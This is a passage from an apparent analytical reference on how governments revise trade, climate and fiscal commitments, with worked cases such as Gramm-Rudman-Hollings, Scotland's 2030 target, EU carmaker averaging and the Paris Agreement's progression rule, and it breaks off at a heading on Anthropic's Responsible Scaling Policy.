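where P is the average yearly value of cooperation, N is the average yearly value when both raise tariffs, and δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a government gives next year compared with this one. The right-hand side is what a government loses by ending cooperation. A severe enough shock can push B above it, and the agreement then collapses for good.

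An escape clause lets a government raise its tariff for a year, pay a cost k and return to the agreement without punishment. Suppose continued cooperation is worth 12 to the government, and raising its tariff would gain it 2 in an ordinary year and 20 in a crisis.

| Cost of escape | Ordinary year | Crisis year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes | Escapes |
| 5 | Complies | Escapes, then returns |
| 15 | Complies | Breaks the agreement for good |

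If the escape clause costs 1 to use, the government gains by using it every year, so the agreement does very little. If it costs 15, using it in a crisis leaves the government with 5 from that year plus 12 from future cooperation, which is less than the 20 it gets by breaking the agreement. If it costs 5, the government uses the clause only in the crisis and then resumes cooperating. Rosendorff and Milner show that countries would agree on a moderate cost when they design the treaty. They also argue that the clause makes agreements easier to reach, which fits Helfer's comparison with insurance.

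In this model, the cost shows that the government intends to comply again and discourages escape when the need is small. It does not have to compensate anyone. The government has to pay visibly because its partners will otherwise treat the tariff as cheating. The international institution mainly checks the payment and tells the other members about it. For an assessor, a payment nobody can see therefore does much less to support a claim of good faith.

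Their evidence is that governments more often used the clause that did not expose them to compensation claims or retaliation. Countries invoked GATT's main escape clause, which entitled exporters to compensation or retaliation, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They invoked its antidumping clause, which gives exporters neither right, more than two thousand times after 1970. In the trade round that created the WTO, negotiators responded to this imbalance by removing the right to retaliate during the first three years of a safeguard. The comparison is suggestive, but the clauses also differ in that antidumping law covers goods sold at unfairly low prices and the main escape clause demanded stronger proof of injury.

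The model fits the old steel safeguard better than the new regulation, because a government that raises a binding does not have to lower it again. The model also assumes identical countries, so it leaves out the problem of Country C, whose retaliation a larger partner could ignore. Its main point still applies, because a binding that a government could raise without consequence would constrain it very little.

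### Does renegotiation usually mean backtracking?

In the steel and gambling cases, governments retreated from their commitments, as they do in many of the renegotiations that reach the news. Most changes to trade agreements strengthen commitments instead. One political scientist studied 310 preferential trade agreements (those that give their members better access than other countries get) signed between 2000 and 2017. He searched newspapers and trade journals for later changes agreed by the original members, and sorted each change by what it did. Members had revised 77 of the agreements, about a quarter, some of them more than once. On average, the revision came a little under seven years into the agreement.

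| Effect of the revision | Number | Share of 147 |
|---|---|---|
| More access in areas already covered | 59 | 40% |
| Administrative changes | 46 | 31% |
| New subjects, such as services | 23 | 16% |
| More access and new subjects | 10 | 7% |
| Less access | 4 | 3% |
| More access in some areas, less in others | 3 | 2% |
| Side agreement, or unclear | 2 | 1% |

Countries revised their agreements sooner if they shared a language or if their votes at the United Nations had grown more alike. Revisions did not come sooner in economic downturns, which suggests that governments were not mostly renegotiating to escape obligations in hard times. Trade between the partners also rose after most kinds of revision, but part of that rise could have happened anyway, since countries that revise their agreements may be ones that already get on well.

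The 3% figure is probably a low estimate of weakening, because a search of press reports is more likely to miss a small, little-publicized retreat than a well-publicized upgrade. The administrative group is also large, and the study raises the possibility that some of its changes are disguised protectionism. A revision that opens markets overall can still weaken a particular promise. Even so, revisions that limit trade would have to be many times more common than the study found to match the 92 that clearly opened it. The consent requirement may partly explain this imbalance, since a partner that stands to lose access can refuse.

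Investment treaties look less reassuring. These treaties, usually between two countries, protect each country's investors in the other, often by letting a foreign company take the host government to international arbitration. Two political scientists tracked 2,043 of them to 2010 and found 177 renegotiations. About 60% of these produced a new treaty, and the rest added a protocol to the old one. The researchers then tested whether governments were more likely to renegotiate after investors brought claims against them.

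Governments that had recently faced claims were more likely to renegotiate their treaties. The model predicts that about 15% of treaties would be renegotiated within thirty years if neither government had faced a recent claim, and about 25% if the two had faced at least three claims in the previous three years. A higher number of claims worldwide did not make renegotiation more likely, so governments seem to have learned what their promises meant mainly from claims against themselves. The result held when the model included other influences, such as a change in the governing party or accession to the EU, which also made renegotiation more likely.

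The study counts renegotiations without coding whether each one made the treaty weaker or stronger, and its examples include both. The Czech Republic, after a run of claims, sought narrower protections for investors and broader security exceptions, while China and Germany added stronger arbitration rights to older treaties. A renegotiation that follows a claim is therefore a reason to compare the old and new texts closely, especially the clause the investor relied on. If the new text narrows that clause while other claims are likely, the government may be weakening the promise to avoid losing again.

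## Checking whether weakening was forbidden: non-backsliding clauses

Article XXVIII lets a state raise or lower a tariff binding, but some commitments allow changes in only one direction. In the deficit example, the ten states might agree that any of them may lower its limit below 3% at any time but that none may raise it. Under this kind of non-backsliding clause, a state that raises its limit breaches the commitment even if it follows the amendment procedure.

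Most real clauses are harder to apply. Drafters may word the ban as an expectation or attach a condition that a complainant can rarely prove.

### The Paris Agreement's progression rule

Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, which usually includes a target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by a given year. Two provisions of the treaty, printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Paris Agreement* (2016), deal with changing a pledge.

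Countries must submit a new pledge every five years. Under Article 4.3, each "successive" pledge "will represent a progression beyond the Party's then current" one and will reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". Because "successive" refers to the next pledge, the article does not clearly cover a pledge that a country rewrites halfway through. "Will" is weaker than "shall", the treaty's usual word for a duty, and "progression" has no minimum size. Each new pledge is compared only with the "then current" one, even if an earlier pledge was stronger.

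Under Article 4.11, a country "may at any time adjust" its existing pledge "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition", even before the next pledge is due. "May" grants permission, and "with a view to" states the purpose of the adjustment without requiring a result. One reading is that permission to strengthen a pledge rules out weakening it. The other is that countries were always free to change pledges they had written themselves, and the clause doesn't limit that freedom.

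If the second reading is right, the two provisions together leave a gap. A country could promise to cut emissions by 50% by 2030, lower the figure to 40% in 2027, and then promise 45% by 2035. The last pledge is a progression beyond the "then current" 40%, although it is weaker than the original 50%. An assessor who compared it only with the "then current" pledge, as the treaty does, would miss the decline.

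The dispute began to matter in practice in 2017, when the United States was debating whether to stay in the agreement. C2ES's *Legal Issues Related to the Paris Agreement* (2017), a brief from an American climate policy institute, concluded that a country could lawfully lower its pledge, though it would probably face criticism. Susan Biniaz, a former State Department lawyer, and the law professor Daniel Bodansky contributed to it. Article 4.2 requires countries to "maintain" successive pledges, but according to the brief, this means only that a country must always have one. Negotiators had also considered and rejected a ban on lowering pledges. Some feared that countries would promise less if they could never lower their pledges, and some thought a country able to adjust its pledge would be less likely to leave.

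Church, a lawyer at the environmental group ClientEarth, called this view the "permissive interpretation" in *Can the US legally weaken its Paris Agreement climate pledge*, and described the treaty as designed to ensure that ambition rises over time despite political swings. *The US and the Paris Agreement*, an essay republished by DIPublico, found a "firm expectation" of progression from one five-year cycle to the next, and considerable discretion over what to pledge in the first place. The negotiating history favours C2ES, because the drafters considered a ban and dropped it. The drafters hoped that flexibility would keep countries in the agreement, but the United States gave notice of withdrawal in early 2025, effective 27 January 2026, although on the permissive reading it could have stayed and lowered its pledge.

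### What the International Court of Justice added

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. Advisory opinions carry great authority but are not binding, unlike judgments, which bind the parties to a case. The Court rejected the argument that Article 4.3 merely encourages countries to strengthen their pledges. It held that "will" is prescriptive there and that a country's pledges "must become more demanding over time".

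The Court also limited what countries may put in a pledge. Each pledge must be able to make an adequate contribution to the agreement's temperature goal, which the Court took to be 1.5°C of warming. Countries must do their utmost to make their pledges reflect their highest possible ambition, and the standard varies with their past emissions and level of development. The Court acknowledged that Article 4.3 does not define exactly what counts as a progression, so a very small improvement might count as one and still fail these other requirements.

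In discussing what pledges must contain, the Court relied on Article 4.3 and did not address Article 4.11, so it left the rules for changing an existing pledge less settled than those for the content of the next one. Its reasoning still counts against the permissive view, because it applied its standards to pledges that countries "maintain" as well as those they prepare. A country that cuts its pledge because the old one has become inconvenient would struggle to show that the new one is its highest possible ambition.

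Under the opinion, a country must make its best efforts to achieve its pledge, but it does not have to succeed. Counting every missed pledge as a breach would therefore wrongly include countries that made their best efforts but fell short of a demanding pledge. It would also overlook countries that breached the agreement by submitting a pledge so weak that they easily met it.

Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, doubts the Court's reading of "will" in Article 4.3. Eleven of the nineteen paragraphs in Article 4 use "shall", and Rajamani argues that the negotiators chose their verbs deliberately. The article's other two uses of "will" are predictions, for example that emissions will take longer to peak in developing countries. Rajamani would read Article 4.3 as a prediction too, one that carries a strong expectation but no duty. The criticism deserves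 some weight because Rajamani was outside counsel for Vanuatu, a vulnerable island state, in the same proceedings and welcomes much of the opinion.

Even if the Court is right, the agreement's own bodies cannot enforce the rule. Rajamani explains that the compliance committee can act when a country fails to submit a pledge, and it has opened proceedings over this against 171 parties, but it is not allowed to examine what a pledge contains. The experts who review countries' progress reports cannot judge whether a pledge is adequate, and the five-yearly global review looks only at collective progress. A country can therefore submit a weaker pledge on time without any of these bodies finding it at fault.

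National courts can do more. In Mexico, Greenpeace challenged the pledge that the government submitted in 2020. According to a lawyer cited by Dialogue Earth, the pledge repeated the 2015 percentages, a 22% cut in greenhouse gases and 51% in black carbon (soot), but changed the baseline in a way that allowed more carbon dioxide. The cuts were measured against the emissions Mexico expected if it did nothing. If that forecast is 1,000 units, a 22% cut leaves 780. If the government raises the forecast to 1,100, the same cut leaves 858.

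According to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Greenpeace v. Instituto Nacional de Ecología y Cambio Climático and Others*, a judge ruled against Greenpeace in July 2021. In September, an appeal court handling a separate injunction request suspended Mexico's 2020 pledge as regressive and restored the 2015 commitments. Climate Action Tracker (2022) treats the case as a win for Greenpeace that led to the pledge's revocation, and records that Mexico submitted a new one in November 2022. The rule against regression, with help from Mexican law, did stop a weaker pledge for a time. But the order is a weak precedent because it was interim and the court did not know about the July ruling.

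### Labour and environmental standards in trade agreements

Many trade agreements contain clauses in which governments promise not to weaken their labour or environmental laws, or exempt companies from them, to gain a commercial advantage. These clauses protect the level each country has set for itself, so a country with weak laws can keep those laws. The clauses usually apply only if the weakening affects trade or investment between the parties.

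That condition keeps trade partners out of purely domestic matters. If a government relaxes the working-time rules for school cleaners, foreign producers lose nothing and have no complaint under the clause. But the cleaners lose as much protection as workers in an export industry would. An assessor therefore can't conclude from the absence of a trade complaint that the government kept its standards.

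Where the industry does export, the complaining government has to link the change in the law to a change in trade. Suppose a country drops a ventilation rule, which cuts its shirt factories' costs by 1%. Shirt exports rise by 4% the following year, but the currency has also weakened and a large foreign competitor has closed. The complainant would have to show how much of the rise came from dropping the rule. The best evidence would be the factories' own accounts, which the owners have good reason not to share. The effect on trade may also be too small to detect, even if the rule mattered a great deal to the workers.

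How hard this is to prove depends on what evidence a panel accepts. The ventilation case is fairly strong if the complainant only has to show that the law lowered costs for firms that compete with foreign producers, but probably hopeless if it must show lost sales or lower prices. Some clauses also depend on the government's purpose, so a minister can dispute the motive by citing simplification or unemployment.

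Partners in a tariff renegotiation can bargain over a forecast of lost trade before the change, but a complainant under a non-lowering clause usually has to prove an effect afterwards, when it is hard to separate from other causes. These clauses may still discourage a government from advertising weaker laws to foreign investors, since the advertisement would supply the evidence a complainant needs. They do much less to discourage quiet exemptions. It is better to record separately whether the standard fell and whether anyone proved an effect on trade, because a failed complaint may settle only the second question.

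### Scotland repeals its 2030 target

Scottish law required the country's emissions to be 56% below a 1990 baseline by 2020, 75% by 2030 and 90% by 2040, with net zero in 2045, according to Holyrood's *In context*. It also set a target for each year in between by spreading the required change evenly, according to the Scottish Government's *Climate Change (Emissions Reduction Targets) (Scotland) Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024). Going from 56% to 75% in ten years takes 1.9 percentage points a year, which gives a target of 65.5% for 2025.

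Ministers had a legal duty to meet these targets, report to the Scottish Parliament on whether they were doing so, and publish plans for the years ahead. The notes list these duties among the principal legal effects of a target, along with a duty on public authorities to help deliver it, but the list does not include a fine. Missing the 2030 target would have put ministers in breach of a statutory duty, and the reports would have made each annual miss public before then.

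In March 2024 the Climate Change Committee, the government's independent advisers, said that meeting the 2030 target was no longer credible. The responsible minister announced "expedited legislation" the next month, according to a Scottish Parliament briefing. The Scottish Parliament passed the *Climate Change (Emissions Reduction Targets) (Scotland) Act 2024* on 5 November, and it received Royal Assent on 22 November, about six years before the old target fell due.

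The earlier law already let ministers change the 2030 figure by regulations. If the advisers recommended a different target, ministers had three months to publish a response, and if they had not laid draft regulations within a year, they had to explain why to Parliament. These rules made a change visible but did not protect the targets from repeal by another Act. The 2024 Act gives the advisers an equivalent role in the new system.

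That system uses carbon budgets, which cap total emissions over a period, normally five years. The Scottish Parliament's *Climate Change (Emissions Reduction Targets) (Scotland) Bill* page gives 2026 as the first year, so no interim limit covers 2025. Ministers must keep within each budget, and Parliament must approve the regulations that set it. The 2045 goal remains. There is a reasonable case for the change, since emissions in a single year can swing for temporary reasons. The government had blamed an earlier missed target mainly on domestic travel picking up after the 2020 Covid lockdown. But that rebound does not explain why the advisers had given up on a target six years away.

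An assessor can compare a five-year total with annual percentages by converting one into the other. The old path for 2026 to 2030 set emissions at 67.4%, 69.3%, 71.2%, 73.1% and 75% below the baseline, an average of 71.2%. A first budget that allows average emissions above 28.8% of the baseline is therefore weaker than the path it replaced, even though the net-zero date has not moved.

According to the explanatory notes, ministers may set a budget as a formula instead of a number of tonnes. The amount it allows can then change during the period, without any amendment to the regulations, if scientists revise their estimate of baseline emissions. Reports on the changeover years also do not have to measure performance against a target, so anyone who wants to know how Scotland did against the old annual figures will have to make the comparison themselves.

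Parliament did tighten the bill's timetable for the next climate plan, but it still released the government from the target that the timetable had served. The government had proposed to drop the March 2025 deadline and produce the plan "as soon as practicable" after setting the first budgets. Under the final Act, ministers must lay a draft within two months of the budget regulations coming into force.

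### Europe's carmakers get three years instead of one

The EU changed its emissions rules for carmakers before the first deadline arrived. A 2019 regulation required each manufacturer to keep the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars and vans it sold each year within a target, or pay a penalty called an excess emissions premium. According to the European Parliament's summary, the amending regulation was meant to give manufacturers the flexibility they needed to meet their 2025 targets, which implies that some were on course to miss them.

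The amendment dates from 17 June 2025. The new Article 4(1a), reproduced by EU Monitor (2025), requires a manufacturer to keep its average emissions over 2025 to 2027 within its average target for those years. Fuels & Lubes' *EU proposes flexibility in CO2 emission standards for 2025-2027* explains that a carmaker can exceed the limit in 2025 or 2026 and make up for it later. The Council of the EU's text also gives manufacturers until the end of 2027 to enter pooling agreements for 2025 or 2026. Manufacturers in a pool count their fleets together, so a company that exceeded its limit in 2025 can still look for a cleaner partner in 2027.

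Suppose three carmakers each sell a million cars a year and have an annual target of 100 grams per kilometre. For each gram over the target, a carmaker pays a premium of €100 per car sold.

| Carmaker | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Premium, each year tested separately | Premium, three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 g | 102 g | 90 g | €1.0 billion | None |
| B | 108 g | 102 g | 96 g | €1.0 billion | €0.6 billion |
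| C | 108 g | 108 g | 108 g | €2.4 billion | €2.4 billion |

A pays nothing because its good third year makes up for the first two. B saves €400 million, while C only gets more time, since the EU now assesses compliance at the end of 2027. A carmaker that had always planned to sell much cleaner cars in 2027 would benefit most, because it could sell dirtier ones in 2025 without paying or changing its plans.

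The regulation's recital, also reproduced by EU Monitor, describes the change as a "one-off flexibility" requested by stakeholders and states that it maintains the targets. In DevelopmentAid's *Commission proposes flexibility to help manufacturers comply with 2025 CO2 emission targets*, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the EU was giving a key industry more flexibility while staying on course for its climate goals. The targets in grams are indeed unchanged, and a manufacturer that complies for the whole period can average no more than before. But the change pre-emptively weakens when the obligation applies, because manufacturers no longer have to meet the target separately in 2025 and 2026 or pay the premium for missing it in those years.

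This case needs two records, one for the carmakers and one for the EU. The carmakers owed the annual limit to the EU, and the EU released them from it, so a company that overshoots in 2025 and catches up by 2027 has complied. The EU also changed its own policy of holding each year's new cars to a limit. It did so during the first year the change covers, before any manufacturer had a full-year average for 2025, much as Canada left Kyoto before its target period closed. "One-off" appears in a recital, which explains a regulation but doesn't limit what the legislature can do next. We will know that the exception was one-off only if annual testing resumes for cars sold in 2028.

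## Checking whether the rule was about to bind: rewritten fiscal rules

To show that a promisor changed a commitment to avoid breaking it, an assessor needs evidence that a breach was coming. That evidence was incomplete when the EU relaxed its car rules, and there was even less of it in the case of Iceland's whaling.

With fiscal rules, it is easier to check whether the limit was about to bind, because governments usually publish both the limit they have accepted and a budget forecast. If both are dated, comparing them can show whether a government revised its limit with room to spare or when a breach was only weeks away.

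### Limits that last

A fiscal rule is a long-lasting numerical limit on a broad budget total, such as the deficit, the debt or spending. The 3% deficit limit in the running example is one. In *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) use the International Monetary Fund's database of these rules to count 122 economies with at least one at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as at the start of the century. More than 100 countries limit their debt, and about as many limit their deficit. Some limits come from national law and others from a group of states, such as the EU or the currency unions of the Caribbean and West Africa.

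Alonso and colleagues dropped Nigeria from the database because it revised its deficit and spending targets so often from one year to the next that they no longer met the "long-lasting" part of that definition. The decision is reasonable, but it means that any compliance rate drawn from the data leaves out governments that constantly rewrite their limits.

### The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings targets

In 1985 the United States ran a federal deficit of $212 billion, or 5.1% of gross domestic product. That December Congress passed, and President Reagan signed, a law commonly known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, after Senators Phil Gramm, Warren Rudman and Ernest Hollings. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) explains that the law set a maximum deficit for each fiscal year, which starts on 1 October, and that the maximum fell to zero in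 1991. If forecasters expected the deficit to exceed the limit by more than $10 billion, the president had to order a sequester, an automatic cancellation of spending that took half its savings from defence and half from other programmes. Social Security and several other large programmes were exempt, so the rest would have faced deeper cuts. Gramm later told the Senate that he and his colleagues had wanted the threat of a sequester to force a compromise, and that the sequester itself was never the aim.

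The trigger was a forecast made shortly before the year began. Congress could therefore get under the limit by delaying a payment or selling an asset, without any lasting change to the budget.

Forecast deficits soon exceeded the limits. In 1986 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's non-partisan forecaster, expected a record deficit of $224 billion that year, against a limit of $171.9 billion. The deficit fell to $150 billion in 1987, partly because a tax reform temporarily raised revenue. But in the summer of 1987 the CBO expected it to rise again, to $181 billion in 1988 and $198 billion in 1989, against limits of $108 billion and $72 billion.

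The warnings about 1988 had begun months earlier. In February 1987 the White House maintained that its budget met the $108 billion deficit limit, while CBO estimated a deficit of $134.4 billion (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1987). By May the White House had conceded the point, and its spokesman said the government was "not quite on target" (Los Angeles Times, *$135-Billion Budget Deficit Seen in Fiscal '88*).

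The official forecast followed on 20 August, in the *Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1988* (1987) by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). OMB, which works for the president, expected a deficit of $136.8 billion, and CBO expected $169.9 billion. The law used the average, $153.4 billion, which was $45.4 billion above the limit. According to the report, Congress was already considering new targets and would resume negotiations on 9 September. Reagan signed the amended law on 29 September, 40 days after the forecast and two days before the fiscal year began.

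| Fiscal year | Limit in the 1985 law ($bn) | Limit in the 1987 law ($bn) | Increase ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 36 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 64 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 64 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 1992 | None set | 28 | – |
| 1993 | None set | 0 | – |

From 1988 to 1991 the new limits allowed $444 billion of deficits in total, against $216 billion under the old ones.

The 1985 law let Congress suspend the limits if either office forecast two consecutive quarters of shrinking output, or if the Commerce Department reported two consecutive quarters of growth below 1%. Neither condition held. Output had grown at annual rates of 4.4% and 2.6% in the first two quarters of 1987, and neither office expected it to shrink in any quarter through the end of fiscal 1988. Congress could not use this escape clause, so it amended the limit.

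But Congress also had a legitimate reason to reopen the law. In July 1986 the Supreme Court had struck down the sequester procedure because it let the Comptroller General, an officer of the legislature, dictate what the president must do. Until Congress repaired the law, cuts could happen only if both houses voted for them. The 1987 act raised the limits, but it also made the trigger automatic again, this time on OMB's figures. An assessor who records the act only as a weakening or only as a strengthening will miss one of these changes.

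The move to OMB's figures may not have weakened the rule further, even though OMB's August deficit forecast was $33.1 billion lower than CBO's, because the act also required OMB to use CBO's technical assumptions and methods and changed the baseline, the deficit expected if policy stayed the same. In August OMB's preliminary estimate under the Senate's version of the bill was between $160 billion and $170 billion, above even the new $144 billion limit, so Congress still had to find savings. In February 1988 CBO estimated that newly enacted laws had cut that year's deficit by $34 billion, although it still expected a deficit of $157 billion. The Minneapolis Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, argued in an article that the targets had restrained federal spending, and predicted that the government would work harder to escape them as pressure to spend grew.

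In a count of breaches, the next year would appear as a success. In the Office of Management and Budget's *Final OMB Sequester Report to the President and Congress for FY 1989* (1988), the director was "pleased to report" a deficit estimate below the $146 billion trigger, the new limit plus the $10 billion margin, so no cuts followed. Under the 1985 law the trigger would have been $82 billion, and the deficit would almost certainly have exceeded it by tens of billions.

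The new limits lasted three years. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Economic and Budget Outlook* (1989) projected a 1990 deficit of $124 billion under Congress's own budget plan, excluding asset sales, when the limit was $100 billion. In October 1990 OMB forecast a deficit of $147.3 billion for fiscal 1991, against a limit of $64 billion. A sequester on that scale would have cut the affected defence programmes by 34.7% and the others by 31.6%. President Bush and congressional leaders instead agreed a five-year, $500 billion deficit-reduction plan, and on 5 November Bush signed a law that replaced the system.

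The new law capped the spending that Congress approves each year and required that new tax and benefit laws, taken together, add nothing to the deficit. It kept deficit targets, but officials adjusted them for changes in the economy, so Congress could not miss them if it obeyed the other two rules. The law replaced a promise about the size of the deficit with a promise about what Congress enacted. The new promise was a weaker limit on the deficit, because a bad economy no longer forced cuts. It was arguably still the better commitment, since it covered things Congress controls and came with real savings.

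### Later deadlines, longer suspensions

Few governments rewrite a limit as openly as Congress did. The Eastern Caribbean Currency Union requires its members to bring public debt down to 60% of gross domestic product. Alonso and colleagues report that since the pandemic it has kept that figure but moved the deadline back by five years, to 2035. A member with debt at 80% in 2029 would have six years left to reach the target instead of one.

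West Africa's monetary union suspended its fiscal rules in April 2020. The pact that contained them has since expired, and the members have not formally reinstated it. This leaves them in much the same position as states that have withdrawn, though none had to give notice.

Costa Rica has exempted certain public bodies or types of spending from its limits. The EU suspended its rules from 2020 to 2023 and rewrote them in 2024, so that each member now follows its own spending path under a plan of four or seven years. The new rules are hard to compare with the old ones because a country's new path may be looser in one year and tighter in another. Other governments have tightened their rules. Chile and Colombia each added a debt rule, and the Dominican Republic passed its first fiscal responsibility law.

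### Revising the rules and exceeding them anyway

More than two-thirds of the countries with fiscal rules changed them at least once between 2020 and 2024, according to Alonso and colleagues, and nearly half of the countries in the sample loosened their targets. Even so, IMF staff reported in September 2025 that about 40% of advanced economies and nearly two-thirds of emerging markets exceeded their own limits. Breaches this common suggest that governments did not revise their rules mainly to avoid breaking them.

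*Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (Acalin, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reports that, four years after the pandemic, countries that exceeded their deficit limits did so by a median of 2.0 to 2.5% of gross domestic product. In most countries, public debt exceeded the ceiling by an average of 25 percentage points of gross domestic product. A government that runs a 5% deficit under a 3% limit has not avoided a breach by redrafting its rule.

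The published totals do not show which countries both revised their rules and exceed their limits, but they imply a minimum overlap. If the two-thirds revision rate holds within each group, at least a third of emerging markets must fall into both categories, since two-thirds of them exceed their limits. Among advanced economies, where only 40% exceed their limits, the overlap could be as small as 7%. So revision has clearly not replaced breach among emerging markets. It might have done so in some advanced economies, and an assessor would have to look at them one by one.

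Several things could produce the combination. Some governments changed rules they had already broken, some loosened their rules too little, and others made changes unrelated to the overshoot, such as adding a debt rule to an existing deficit rule. The pandemic is also only part of the explanation. Alonso and colleagues find that about 60% of advanced economies and 40% of emerging markets were already failing to comply with their debt rules between 2009 and 2019.

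These rates also depend on how the compiler treats suspended rules. Acalin and colleagues calculate compliance with deficit rules in two ways. The first ignores suspensions and counts any deficit above the limit as non-compliant. The second counts every year under an escape clause as compliant. They also report the judgement of national authorities and IMF country teams. The choice of method matters more as escape clauses spread. IMF staff estimate that two-thirds of fiscal rules had one by 2024, double the share in 2000. Many of these clauses set no end date, and Acalin and colleagues find that governments often extended suspensions by three to four years even after the shock had subsided.

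*Sustaining Compliance with Fiscal Rules* (Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2024) compared targets with results in 14 Latin American and Caribbean countries from 2000 to 2023 and found that governments met their rules 68% of the time. Over the same period, 71% of the deficit rules came to allow larger deficits and 67% of the debt rules came to allow more debt. Compliance fell in each crisis and recovered afterwards, and Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia think looser targets help explain the recoveries. Only rules that adjust the deficit for the economic cycle generally held steady or became stricter.

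A limit can also loosen without an amendment. Many spending ceilings in the region rise with inflation. Between 2020 and 2022 prices rose faster than forecasters had expected, so the ceilings rose too, and compliance peaked in 2022 without much restraint by governments.

### Why not simply forbid revision?

The economic case for a fiscal rule is that a government tends to borrow more than the country would choose if it took the whole future into account, because the government gets the credit for spending now while later governments and taxpayers bear much of the cost. A limit on borrowing corrects for this bias. The case for flexibility is that some years call for heavy borrowing, and the government often knows better than outsiders whether this is one of them. If outsiders could always tell, the rule could list the exceptions in advance.

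Suppose the best deficit for a country is 2% in an ordinary year and 5% in a crisis, and the government always wants 1.5 points more than the best figure. With no rule, it runs a deficit of 3.5% or 6.5%, which is 1.5 points too high every year. Under a 3% limit that it always obeys, the deficit is one point too high in ordinary years and two points too low in a crisis. If a crisis comes one year in ten, the average error under the limit is 1.1 points, so the limit is worth having. If crises come in more than half of years, the country does better without it.

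If the government can raise the limit whenever it declares a crisis, and nobody can check the claim, it will declare one every year and the error returns to 1.5 points. But if an independent body can confirm a crisis and allow exactly 5%, the average error falls to 0.9 points, lower than with the fixed limit or no limit. Flexibility therefore does little harm when someone other than the promisor can verify the reason for using it. In Rosendorff and Milner's trade model, having to pay to use an excuse discourages governments from making false claims. A government that rewrites its own budget rule usually pays nobody, so the assessor has to rely on evidence instead.

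Fatás, Gootjes and Mawejje, in *Dynamic effects of fiscal rules*, followed 108 countries and found that adopting a rule improved the budget balance before interest payments by about 1% of gross domestic product over ten years. The effect faded in countries with weak institutions and where governments had adopted the rule in bad economic times. Acalin and colleagues observe that added flexibility alone has not improved compliance, but they find a benefit from correction mechanisms, which set in advance what a government must do after an overshoot. In six countries with well-designed mechanisms, including Poland and Costa Rica, borrowing costs fell by about 0.3 percentage points within six months and 0.75 within a year, compared with similar economies that lacked effective rules. The sample is small, but lenders seem to value a rule more when it includes a plan for returning to it.

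### A test of timing

Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia judge each year by the limit in force when the year began, even if the government lawfully changes it partway through. In their example, a country with a deficit limit of 1.5% sees during the year that its deficit will reach 1.8% and raises the limit to 2%. They count that year as a failure and apply the 2% limit only from the next one. By the same standard, the government in this reference's opening example, which raised its limit to 4.5% in October, would have failed that year even though it did not legally breach its rule.

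The American cases show what this safeguard catches and what it lets through.

| | 1987 rewrite | 1990 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year at stake | 1988 | 1991 |
| Limit before the change | $108bn | $64bn |
| Last official forecast | $153.4bn | $147.3bn |
| Forecast overshoot | $45.4bn | $83.3bn |
| Start of the fiscal year | 1 October 1987 | 1 October 1990 |
| Date of the change | 29 September 1987 | 5 November 1990 |
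| Limit at the start of the year | $144bn | $64bn |

Bush signed the replacement five weeks into the year, so the safeguard applies the old $64 billion limit to 1991. Reagan signed two days before the year began, so the safeguard would apply the new $144 billion limit to 1988, and the old one would not count. An assessor can close this gap by using the limit in force when a credible forecast first showed an overshoot. For 1988, that forecast came in February 1987, when the limit was $108 billion.

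The assessor can then compare the date of the change with the date of that forecast and the date when the government would have missed the limit. A change made while forecasts were well within the old limit is routine, even if it raises the limit a great deal. A change made after forecasts showed an overshoot, but before the overshoot happened, is probably avoidance.

It also helps to compare the new limit with the old forecast. A government that expects 1.8% and chooses 2% has probably worked backwards from its forecast. Congress did not quite do that in 1987, because the new limit still required savings, so the rewrite avoided most of the overshoot but not all of it. Finally, the assessor should look for another event that explains the timing of the change, such as a review scheduled years before, a court ruling, or a shock that meets the conditions of the rule's escape clause. The 1986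 ruling explains why Congress reopened the law, but not why it added $36 billion to the limit for 1988. How the year counts in a rate of kept commitments depends on the denominator.

### Where the timing misleads

The test depends on the accuracy of the forecast. An assessor who relied on White House forecasts in early 1987 would have seen no overshoot until May, three months after CBO reported one. Governments that forecast their own compliance can delay the evidence until they have changed the rule, so that the change looks routine. An independent forecaster is the obvious remedy, but fewer than half of the countries with fiscal rules have a fiscal council, a public watchdog that checks such figures.

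Distant deadlines cause a different problem. Alonso and colleagues point out that some limits, including Britain's and the Eastern Caribbean's, bind only some years ahead, so a country can be well above the limit today and still comply. A forecast for 2035 is too uncertain to show an overshoot, and a government that extends the deadline early enough will never appear to have been close to a breach. For these rules, it is more useful to check whether debt is falling fast enough to meet the limit by the deadline. If debt was falling too slowly and the government moved the deadline, the extension deserves the same suspicion as a late rewrite. The test of whether a rule was about to bind also has no date to use when a ceiling rises by formula, as the inflation-linked ones did in 2022.

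A real shock produces the opposite error. When the pandemic struck, revenue fell, emergency spending rose, and forecasts exceeded the limits within weeks. A government that then raised its limit would fail the check on every date, even though keeping the old limit could have done serious harm. Alonso and colleagues describe revision after severe shocks as common, and so many countries changed their rules in the same few years that a shared cause seems more likely than a shared wish to escape them.

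Later events usually distinguish the cases. A shock can justify a larger deficit while it lasts, and it may leave so much debt that the government cannot get back under the old ceiling for years. But it does not explain a permanently higher deficit limit, or a suspension that continues three years after the economy has recovered. If the government set an end date when it made the change and kept to it, the assessor can treat the change as an escape, even if it was written as an amendment. Without an end date, the assessor may have to leave the case open for several years to see whether the government restores the limit.

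## Comparing versions of one framework: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

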